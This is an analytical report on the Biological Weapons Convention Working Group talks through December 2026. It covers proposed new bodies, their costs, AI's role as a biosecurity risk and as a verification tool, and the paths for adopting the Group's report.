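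Russia said it could support the agency if it reported to the UN Security Council. Other delegations replied that it should be independent and answer to the Convention's members. They have the better argument, because the agency's reports to the Council would face the same vetoes as a complaint under Article VI.

Cost is the most obvious objection to any new organization. One with half the OPCW's budget would cost about €41 million a year. A state that pays 0.5 per cent of the Convention's costs would owe about €205,000, compared with $7,000 under the $1.4 million budget. Wealthy countries could easily pay their shares if they thought the security was worth it, but even the smaller sums have been hard to collect, and nearly every government would have to be persuaded to pay far more.

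The other objection is that States Parties have not yet decided what they want to verify, so they cannot know how many inspectors or laboratories an organization would need. Participants in the December 2024 debate clearly recognized that the two mechanisms would require a larger ISU, and that a full organization would follow if negotiations to strengthen the Convention succeeded. Governments followed much the same order with the chemical treaty, agreeing on the inspections before a preparatory commission built the OPCW.

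Waiting to create an organization would also delay work it could do while governments were still negotiating, such as training inspectors and running trial visits. Delegates were less sure whether the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) should take on extra work to support those negotiations. Some also asked whether the unit was still the right model and where it should be located as it grew.

The October draft leaves open who would run a strengthened convention, and asks both States Parties and the OEWG to look further into "a dedicated organization or other international agency". According to CBW Events, former Review Conference president Leonardo Bencini told delegates in August 2026 that the two mechanisms were "the first step towards creating a more solid institutional framework". If the OEWG reports in 2032, the ISU will probably have to run both mechanisms for at least their first four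 years.

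## How did artificial intelligence enter the negotiations?

Artificial intelligence first came up in the Working Group in August 2023, when delegates held their opening debate on science. They mentioned it more often than any other technology, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Speakers worried that AI could find cheaper ways to make pathogens more infectious or harder to treat. They also hoped it would lead to cheaper drugs and detect outbreaks earlier by finding patterns in health data.

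For the next two years, AI was discussed mainly in scientific bodies and at side events. In November 2023, the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies that helped write the Tianjin Guidelines, held an online meeting on what AI might mean for biosecurity and for cooperation under the Convention (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

AI became a political subject in September 2025, when President Trump proposed using it to verify compliance with the Convention. Since then, speakers have treated it as a danger, as a tool for catching violators and as a benefit that richer countries should share. Their requests differ in each case, and most of the detailed ones have come from outside experts, not governments.

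### AI as a danger

Delegates have had several chances to learn about the risks between sessions. On 26 November 2025, UNIDIR and the ISU ran an online briefing on AI tools for designing molecules and organisms, titled *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (UNIDIR, 2025). On 5 February 2026, four days before the Eighth Session, they followed it with *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2026), on the most advanced general-purpose systems.

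The warnings in the formal meetings were vaguer at first. When the December 2025 session opened, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, spoke of rapid scientific advances with "dual use potential". Meyer said that biotechnology had transformed what people could conceive of as a biological weapon. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) does not record either of them mentioning AI.

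Meyer mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) when he opened the Ninth Session on 17 August 2026. He pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses "not previously seen in nature", and said this created new security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that these capabilities could outpace states' collective ability to govern them. He proposed no measures on AI, and seems to have raised it mainly to persuade delegates to compromise on the text they already had.

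Meyer did not name the reports. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and only 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the AI's developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The experiment showed that AI can design a whole working virus, but skilled people with a well-equipped laboratory had to build and test the designs.

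On 7 December 2026 Guterres made AI a main theme of his message to the Tenth Session. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, he said that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", and that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". Like Meyer, he cited the danger as a reason to finish the existing report, which he urged delegates to agree on that week. He also asked states to carry it out without delay and give the new mechanisms enough staff and money.

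This is a good argument for the science mechanism, which could advise governments on how serious the danger is, but a weaker one for some other parts of the report. A government that wants biological weapons can already hire biologists, though AI might help them design something new. AI could make more difference to individuals and small groups who lack that expertise. The Convention reaches them mainly through the laws each state adopts under Article IV, and the draft sets no minimum standard for those laws. Inspectors who visit declared laboratories are unlikely to find someone working alone.

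Some people want a separate international agreement against using AI to create biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls such proposals "disconnected from reality". A new ban would add little, since the Convention already prohibits biological weapons regardless of how they are designed. An agreement could add duties for AI companies, such as testing their models for dangerous biological abilities before release. But governments would have to agree on how to inspect AI models, and they have not yet agreed on how to inspect vaccine plants.

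### President Trump's proposal

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

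The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The White House did not publish a plan or the prepared text. Zanders, who runs The Trench, compared the delivery with the transcript and concluded that Trump was reading the sentence on verification from a script. The administration had therefore probably approved the idea. Trump's improvised remarks afterwards were about AI in general and did not explain how the system would work.

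The proposal was less of a break with earlier US policy than it seemed. In a working paper earlier in the talks, the United States had argued that verifying a ban on biological weapons was a "unique" challenge that needed a different approach from those used for other weapons of mass destruction. An AI system could be part of such an approach.

Over the next three months, US officials broadened the idea but did not make it more specific. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "trustworthy 21st century tools", especially AI, for enforcement, verification and implementation.

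The Working Group's December session was the obvious place for the United States to give details of its initiative, but it did not submit a working paper. The United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a side event on the subject on 11 December. The US mission had briefed several governments a few days before the session. One person who attended told The Trench that the initiative was enough to keep people busy for a couple of years but had no substance or concrete vision.

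The fullest explanation came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during that year's one-day MSP. The US delegation advertised it with a flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), on which one of the questions for discussion was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, suggested that AI could:

- help states complete their CBM reports, and improve the CBMs themselves;
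- flag research that might be a problem;
- monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and help investigators work out who was responsible;
- screen orders for made-to-order DNA, so that suppliers do not sell dangerous material to the wrong people.

Most of these uses would help a government protect itself or carry out the Convention at home, but would reveal much less about what another government is doing. DiNanno mentioned verification in his final paragraph, where he called for "new thinking", but did not connect it with AI. A representative of a non-governmental organization then asked how anyone could prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked and keep governments' confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the questions.

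The August 2026 session also opened without a US paper on the subject. CBW Events reported that the only working paper available was from Iran. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) describes the US delegation's doubts that week about "legally-binding" verification measures. Those doubts are hard to reconcile with Trump's proposal, because an AI system would be far more useful if states had a legal duty to give it accurate data.

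### How others responded

Russia responded with surprising warmth. Two days after the speech, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant". Reuters quoted him as saying that Russia was ready to join a general renunciation of biological weapons and that it would be good to "formalise it" internationally. The Russian state news agency TASS reported that he wanted the initiative in writing.

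Peskov mainly welcomed Trump's call to end the development of biological weapons, which both countries had promised to do in 1972. He did not offer in those remarks to let AI examine Russian laboratories. His interest in a formal document fits Russia's long-standing demand for a binding treaty.

Other governments said little in public, according to The Trench, but several specialists welcomed the attention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, called it "welcome and timely" for a head of state to make the issue a priority. NTI had already used machine learning in work on nuclear proliferation.

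Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that specialists were paying too much attention to the technical details. He found both strong scepticism and considerable enthusiasm among them about AI's usefulness for verification, but nobody who thought AI could handle verification alone. He advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and suggest projects that would appeal to Trump, such as the United States supplying poorer countries with American AI tools for medical research and for preparing CBM reports.

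This was sensible tactical advice, since a president's interest can bring money and staff that diplomats in Geneva cannot. But Fluegel warned that the opportunity was shrinking, because the administration had done nothing since the speech. The United States submitted no paper the following August, which suggests that he was right to worry.

### What data an AI system would need

Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that AI could analyse verification data much faster than people can, but that the Convention has no agreed process for collecting the data or following up on the results. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, recommends that states define what a verification mechanism is for before designing tools to support it. That order seems right, because a system for finding gaps in declarations would need different data from one for finding secret laboratories.

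The main candidates are:

| Data | What AI could look for | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBM reports | Gaps, and contradictions between one year and the next | Nobody checks the answers, and some states never report |
| Scientific papers and patents | Research that does not fit a state's declarations | A weapons programme would not publish its most important work |
| Trade records | Purchases that a declared plant does not seem to need | Companies and governments keep much of the detail confidential |
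| Laboratories' own records | Missing entries or unexplained changes in stocks | The laboratory controls what goes into the records |
| Orders for made-to-order DNA | Requests for dangerous genetic material | Customers' designs are commercial secrets |

CBM reports would be the easiest place to start using AI, since few officials now read other countries' reports. Software could translate them and show what had changed since the previous year. Even this would be controversial if the software compared the reports with outside sources, which Iran does not want the ISU to do.

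SIPRI (2026) notes that laboratories are moving from paper to digital records, which gives software much more detailed information to examine. It also suggests that distributed ledgers, shared digital records that no single user can change without others noticing, could be used with AI to support laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. But a ledger protects an entry only after someone has made it, so it would also preserve any false data a laboratory entered.

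### What errors it would make

Suppose software scans a million biology papers in a year, and ten of them contain traces of a hidden weapons programme. Even if it finds all ten, wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless papers would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Checking each alarm for an hour would occupy about six analysts full-time, while the ISU has four regular posts. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but would probably miss some real cases.

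These figures are invented, and a good system might do much better. But this would be hard to test, because AI could learn from only a few known weapons programmes, most of which predate modern biotechnology. The software would therefore have to look mainly for unusual activity, but much good science is unusual too. The Convention also bans activities because of their purpose, which may not appear in the data.

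The errors would also affect some countries more than others. A country that publishes its research and keeps detailed digital records gives the software more to flag than one that publishes almost nothing. Unless the designers corrected for this, countries could attract suspicion for being open. A government could also learn what triggers an alarm and arrange its purchases and publications to avoid it.

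A trial would be the best way to measure these errors. In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson proposes a "digital verification exercise", in which states would use AI to search public information and trade data for simulated violations. The October 2025 draft already encourages trials of verification measures, and Nelson wants the Group to mention digital exercises explicitly.

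A digital exercise would cost much less than a practice inspection. Organizers could also hide many invented violations in the data and count how many the software found, which would be hard to do in real laboratories. The result would still depend on how realistic the invented cases were, and a state with years to prepare might hide its work better than the organizers did. Even so, delegates would learn far more from a trial than from the general claims they have heard so far, and a few interested governments could run one without waiting for consensus.

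### Who would trust the results

Even an accurate system would be of little use if governments did not believe its findings. If an American company ran it, Russia, China and Iran would probably refuse to supply confidential data and might suspect that the developers had trained it to overlook American laboratories. The United States would presumably object just as strongly to a Chinese system. This is a problem for Fluegel's suggestion, because the chance to export American AI might interest Trump but could make other governments trust the system less.

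A UN body would be more acceptable as the operator, but the ISU has neither the staff nor a mandate to judge compliance. Governments could instead run their own software on public data without anyone's permission. Any finding they presented in Geneva would then be one state's accusation against another, much like Russia's allegations in 2022, and the accused state could produce a contrary finding from its own software.

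Governments would have more reason to trust a shared system if they could all see the documents behind an alarm and repeat the analysis themselves. This favours fairly simple software with a published method, even if a secret system were somewhat more accurate. A system that "everyone can trust" would also have to examine American biodefence laboratories. That would require openness from the United States, which rejected the 2001 protocol partly to protect national security and business information.

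Lentzos thinks AI can help find anomalies and analyse public information, but cannot replace declarations, consultations and, when necessary, visits. Someone would still have to ask the accused government for an explanation. She cites a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a London organization that specializes in verification. The study found that open-source analysis and remote sensing could improve monitoring from outside a site, but that no single measure could ensure compliance.

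AI would therefore be most useful for deciding where people should look first. Its mistakes would matter less there, because a false alarm would lead to a question instead of an accusation. But states still have no agreed way to ask such questions quickly under the Convention, and AI cannot provide one.

### AI as a benefit to share

Developing countries' main demand in the Group is better access to biotechnology, which increasingly depends on AI. Laboratories need specialized computer chips as well as biological equipment to study proteins or design vaccines with AI, and many countries have very few such chips.

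Nelson proposes treating computing power as a form of assistance under Article X. The draft's annex on the cooperation mechanism refers to exchanges of "equipment", which many people take to mean physical objects. She wants the Group to clarify that the term includes time on cloud computers and paid access to AI models over the internet. A donor could then help a laboratory without shipping chips or handing over a model that the recipient could copy or alter.

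Donors would probably like this arrangement because they could watch for misuse and cut off access if they found any. The same control would be a problem for some recipients. A laboratory that relied on an American cloud service could lose it overnight if the United States imposed sanctions on its country, but it could keep using a machine it already owned. The provider might also be able to see what the laboratory was working on.

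The proposal would extend the old argument about export refusals to a new kind of technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes delegates as still divided in August 2026 over how far states may restrict transfers. Calling computing time "equipment" would not settle that dispute, but it would make it easier for a government to include the cost in a project proposal.

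Sharing AI could also make verification fairer. If only wealthy countries could run the software, poorer ones could be examined without being able to check the findings. SIPRI suggests using cooperation and assistance to support "responsible and equitable adoption" of the new tools. In practice this would mean training analysts as well as paying for computers.

### Whether the report should name AI

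The science section of the Working Group's October 2025 draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not mention AI. It encourages states to monitor these technologies and share what they learn. It also asks states to take account of national circumstances and relevant international instruments when they develop measures to prevent the misuse of biology that these technologies might make possible. CBW Events' account of the opening day of the August 2026 session describes disputed passages, but no argument over whether to name AI.

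The broad phrase will still make sense if another technology becomes more worrying than AI, and delegates do not have to agree on what counts as AI. The Convention itself has lasted partly because its ban does not depend on a list of agents. But such a broad phrase gives governments no particular reason to act on AI, and officials could satisfy the recommendation by monitoring other technologies instead.

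Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to these paragraphs would change little in law, because the paragraphs mostly encourage voluntary action and Article IV already applies to biological weapons work that uses AI. The explicit mention might still help an official persuade an industry ministry that the Convention concerns software companies as well as laboratories.

It would matter more in the annex on the science mechanism. Nelson wants the Group to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first broad theme. She points out that developers update AI models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, and she does not want the new body to spend another year deciding what to study. Her proposal is probably the most useful of those made, because it would give scientists a definite task without committing governments to any conclusion. Sana Zakaria, another panellist, wants the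 mechanism's findings on AI to reach governments soon enough to help them find weaknesses in their laws and request assistance.

Nelson also proposes extending the passage on codes of conduct to "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology", because many of them have no training in biosecurity. The addition would fit best in the draft's general sentence on codes, though Russia has proposed deleting that sentence.

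A third panellist, Geoffrey Otim, suggests a more ambitious measure, a common safety framework for AI tools that design biological molecules and organisms. It would harmonize the filters that block dangerous requests, restrict access to the riskiest tools, set out developers' responsibilities and describe what auditors should check. It would also include help for the Global South, so that safety rules did not deny poorer countries useful tools. If one company refused a user, common rules would make it harder for that user to find another with weaker safeguards. But governments would first have to decide which tools were dangerous, and then get companies to cooperate.

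The Group's last scheduled week is far too short to negotiate a framework like this. Its report could name AI as the science mechanism's first theme in one sentence, and the Tenth Review Conference could still choose that theme if the report left it out.

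## How could the Working Group's report take effect?

The Working Group can only make recommendations, so adopting its report would not create any of the bodies it describes. A conference of all States Parties would then have to act on the recommendations. Under the 2022 mandate, that could be the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, or a Special Conference before it.

Some measures could take effect sooner than others. A conference can set up a committee or add posts to the ISU by its own decision, without ratification by any parliament. Both mechanisms and the OEWG could start this way. A verification treaty would need signatures and ratifications, which take years. Much of Annex I of the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft only encourages governments to take steps, such as opening a laboratory to foreign visitors, that they can take without waiting for a conference.

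### The Special Conference procedure

The procedure dates from 1991, when States Parties were setting up the VEREX group and wanted a way to act on its report before the next Review Conference. The BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) describes it in a few lines:

1. All States Parties receive the report.
2. A majority of them ask the depositaries for a conference to examine it.
3. A preparatory committee meets.
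4. The conference meets and decides "on any further action".

The Convention has 189 States Parties, so a majority is 95. Russia is one of the three depositaries, but it could not refuse the request, because the 1991 text gives the depositaries no discretion once a majority has asked. Russia could still block any decision at the conference, which would in practice decide by consensus.

States Parties have used the procedure once, for the 1994 conference that created the Ad Hoc Group. The conference met a year after VEREX finished its report and went well beyond examining the report, so the power to decide on "any further action" is broad.

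At the same pace, a report adopted on 11 December 2026 would reach a Special Conference in December 2027, by which time the Review Conference may already have met. Governments could move faster, but they would have to pay for two conferences and two preparatory committees within about a year. The procedure made more sense in 2024, when Meyer wanted to use it for the two mechanisms and the Review Conference was three years away. It could become useful again after 2027 if the OEWG finishes its work well before 2032.

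### Where the talks stood on 7 December 2026

The Tenth Session opened on Monday 7 December. Blick's *L’IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l’ONU* (2026) quoted Guterres as calling it a "crucial moment". That day's news reports, including Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026), focused on his message and mentioned no new agreement on the text.

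Delegates had 30 hours of scheduled meetings, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. They were back in the Tempus Building, where the December 2024 talks had failed. In August they had met in the Assembly Hall. CBW Events thought the small meeting rooms one floor below it had made the small groups more effective than they would have been in Tempus.

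The table shows the main points still open when the August session closed. The facilitators planned to continue consulting before December.

| Issue | Position on 21 August 2026 | Who was consulting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus in the new bodies | Meyer had set it aside on 17 August | Meyer |
| Role of the MSP | Meyer had set it aside on 17 August | Meyer |
| Sanctions and transfer restrictions | Delegates had agreed on part of the text | India and Norway |
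| Cooperation fund, and observers in its Steering Group | No agreement | Canada and South Africa |
| Verification | Nearly all the OEWG's subjects agreed; "legally-binding" still in question | Netherlands |
| Science mechanism | Balance of experts and conflicts of interest still open | Pakistan |
| Tianjin Guidelines | No agreement on whether or how to mention them | Meyer |
| New ISU posts | Number left blank | Nobody, until the rest is settled |

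Guthrie wrote after the August session that delegates make their final compromises only when time is very short, but that other negotiations have failed because delegates left too much for the last days. Neither observation helps much in predicting the outcome of this negotiation.

The Working Group could end with a report that every state accepts because its key phrases don't commit any of them to anything. Something similar happened in November 2026 at the five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also works by consensus in Geneva. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. By Saturday morning, states had settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status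 they left open.

### What the Meeting of States Parties must decide

The annual MSP follows on 14–16 December. It has to set the dates of the Review Conference, according to CBW Events. It will probably also arrange for a preparatory committee. The 2020 MSP did so before the Ninth Review Conference, according to the United Nations. Meyer is due to update the December meeting on the Working Group.

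The 2026 Meeting of States Parties (MSP) is the last annual meeting in the programme adopted in 2022, so no later MSP could set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference if this one failed to. It will probably set them, since even the stalled December 2025 MSP fixed the dates for 2026. Some delay would be tolerable, since the Ninth Review Conference was due by 2021 but the pandemic delayed it until 2022. However, the mandate of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) ends in 2027, so a long postponement would leave the unit's future in doubt.

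Governments will choose the conference dates at a meeting that starts a weekend after the Working Group's final one, so they will already know how the group ended. An early conference would let the new bodies start sooner if the group has produced a full report, while a later one would leave more time to negotiate if it has failed.

### If the Group adopts a full report

The estimates below assume that the Review Conference ends in December 2027. The last one closed on 16 December 2022, and the body it created first met three months later, so March 2028 is a reasonable guess for the first meeting of a new body.

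| Outcome in December 2026 | What the Review Conference could adopt | Earliest first meeting of a new body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full report | Both mechanisms, the OEWG, a larger ISU and the measures in Annex I | About March 2028 |
| Partial report | The agreed parts, and anything delegates settle during 2027 | About March 2028 if a body's rules are complete; possibly 2033 if they are not |
| No report | Renewal of the ISU and probably a modest work programme | Probably 2033, unless governments revive the draft during 2027 |

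With a full report, the OEWG could well be the first to meet, because it is open to every State Party and its members don't have to be chosen. The science mechanism's Review Group would have to wait 60 days for governments to nominate experts. The cooperation mechanism's Steering Group could meet once the conference had chosen its members. Under the October 2025 draft, however, no project would go ahead until all States Parties had approved the first programme, probably at the end of 2028.

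Delegations at the Review Conference could reopen any part of the report, though a government that had joined the consensus on it a year earlier would have to explain why it had changed its position.

On 17 August 2026, Meyer told delegates that they might need to find ways for the Tenth Review Conference to put some of the decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, he said, the conference might only start a process, and States Parties would have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032, to carry out the measures.

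For example, if the 2027 conference created the Steering Group and the Reporting Committee but ran out of time to appoint their members, both could stay empty until 2032 because the dispute over the MSP's powers is unsettled.

States Parties could avoid most of this by preparing during 2027. Governments could nominate candidates before the conference opened, and the preparatory committee could check that the lists were balanced and estimate the first year's costs. The conference could then create the bodies and fill them on the same day. These steps require no new powers, but governments would have to agree to them before knowing whether the mechanisms would exist.

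### If the report is partial

A partial report would also need consensus. Even the green text is only provisional, so delegates would have to agree on what to leave out and cannot just cut the open paragraphs and adopt the rest.

They could drop only the disputed sentences, such as those on how the new bodies make decisions. This is the quickest method, but it could create bodies that do not work. A scientific committee without agreed rules could get stuck at its first meeting, much as the MSP has.

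Or they could leave out a whole topic, for example by recommending the two mechanisms but not the OEWG. But Iran has insisted on equal treatment of the topics, and Russia stopped a similar plan in 2024. CBW Events suggested in 2025 that any package should also include something on the less prominent topics, such as national laws and help after an attack. That seems right and fairly easy to do, since delegates have already agreed on much of the text on those topics.

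The weakest outcome would be a short procedural report, with the unfinished draft going to the Review Conference as a paper from the Chair or from interested governments. Delegates could keep working on the draft in the preparatory committee. They would then have about three weeks at the conference, which also has to review the Convention's articles.

### If there is no report

The Review Conference would still take place, because its authority comes from the Convention and not from the Working Group. It could renew the ISU's mandate, agree on a programme of meetings and review the Convention's articles. Any government could submit the draft text as its own proposal.

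The conference could probably establish the mechanisms without recommendations from the Group. The 2022 decisions link the two, but a Review Conference can change what an earlier one decided. Governments' willingness would be the greater difficulty. Guthrie, writing in CBW Events, finds it hard to see what the conference could produce after a failure, because many governments would not want to pay for four more years of a process that might lead nowhere. If they did create another working group, it would probably report in 2032, so the first new body would meet in 2033.

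Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, gave a stronger warning on 21 August 2026, his last working day in Geneva. He told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and they would be back where they were in 2021, rather than 2022, because "we are not going to repeat what we have done here".

There is some historical support for Bencini's view. The chair of the Fifth Review Conference's drafting committee released a draft declaration on the conference's final morning, 7 December 2001, which the Acronym Institute reproduced with the contested language in bold. The conference broke up that day without adopting it, and the long deadlock over verification followed. Bencini had also seen for himself how quickly knowledge disappears. According to the United Nations transcript, he looked round the room and saw few faces from 2022.

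But Bencini probably overstated how much would be lost. The drafts are public, and negotiators can reuse them, as they have reused work from the 1990s. Much of the design of both mechanisms reappeared in a new draft within a year of the December 2024 failure. Bencini also had a reason to be dramatic, since he said he hoped the warning would encourage delegations to be more flexible. A failure would leave most of the text intact, but governments could be unwilling to use it for a decade. The ban on biological weapons would remain in force either way.

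### The Geneva Protocol

Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an alternative forum. He thinks it could cover investigations of alleged use and scientific advice to support them.

The Protocol's parties have met before, in January 1989, when they and other interested states held a conference in Paris and reaffirmed the ban on use. A similar conference could set its own agenda and would not carry over the Working Group's disputes about the fund or the MSP. It could also ask states to withdraw their remaining reservations, some of which keep a right to retaliate in kind. In 1991, the BWC's Third Review Conference called for the withdrawal of reservations related to the Convention.

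The Protocol, however, deals only with use. A state that secretly made weapons but never used them would break the Convention but not the Protocol. Russia's 2022 accusations concerned laboratories and research, so an investigator whose mandate covered only attacks would have had little to examine. The Protocol also has no secretariat or budget, and states that disagree in the Working Group would disagree there too. It could support the Convention but does not replace what the Working Group was asked to build.

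### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism already does part of what a Geneva Protocol conference might set up. The Secretary-General can use it to open an investigation without a Security Council vote, as happened in 2013 over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Syria. The mechanism has no standing inspectorate and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate.

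On 20 October 2026, Russia and 17 other states requested a review of the mechanism's rules, which date from 1989. Sputnik points out that the core principles and procedures have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. The 2007 update that Russia's opponents cite does not contradict this, because it covered the technical appendices.

A review is reasonable in itself, since laboratory methods have changed greatly since 1989. The risk is that governments would use it to gain control over when an investigation starts or who takes part. How serious that risk is is hard to judge, because Sputnik did not report any specific changes the 18 states want. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor may have to handle the request.

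China, Iran and the Soviet Union all attended the 1991 Review Conference, which welcomed the same rules by consensus. States Parties also agreed there to "cooperate fully" with the Secretary-General's investigations. Governments that want to keep the mechanism as it is therefore have a good answer to any suggestion that its rules were imposed on others.

The mechanism has one clear advantage over the Convention in that no single state can veto changes to it. The General Assembly and its committees decide by vote, and Russia's 2022 proposal failed in such a vote. But like the Geneva Protocol, the mechanism covers only alleged use, so it cannot be used to check a declared laboratory or reassure anyone about a vaccine plant.

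Its most useful improvements may not need a review. Interested governments can pay to train more of the nominated experts and test whether laboratories in different regions get the same result from the same sample. They could start both in 2027, whatever the Working Group decides by Friday.
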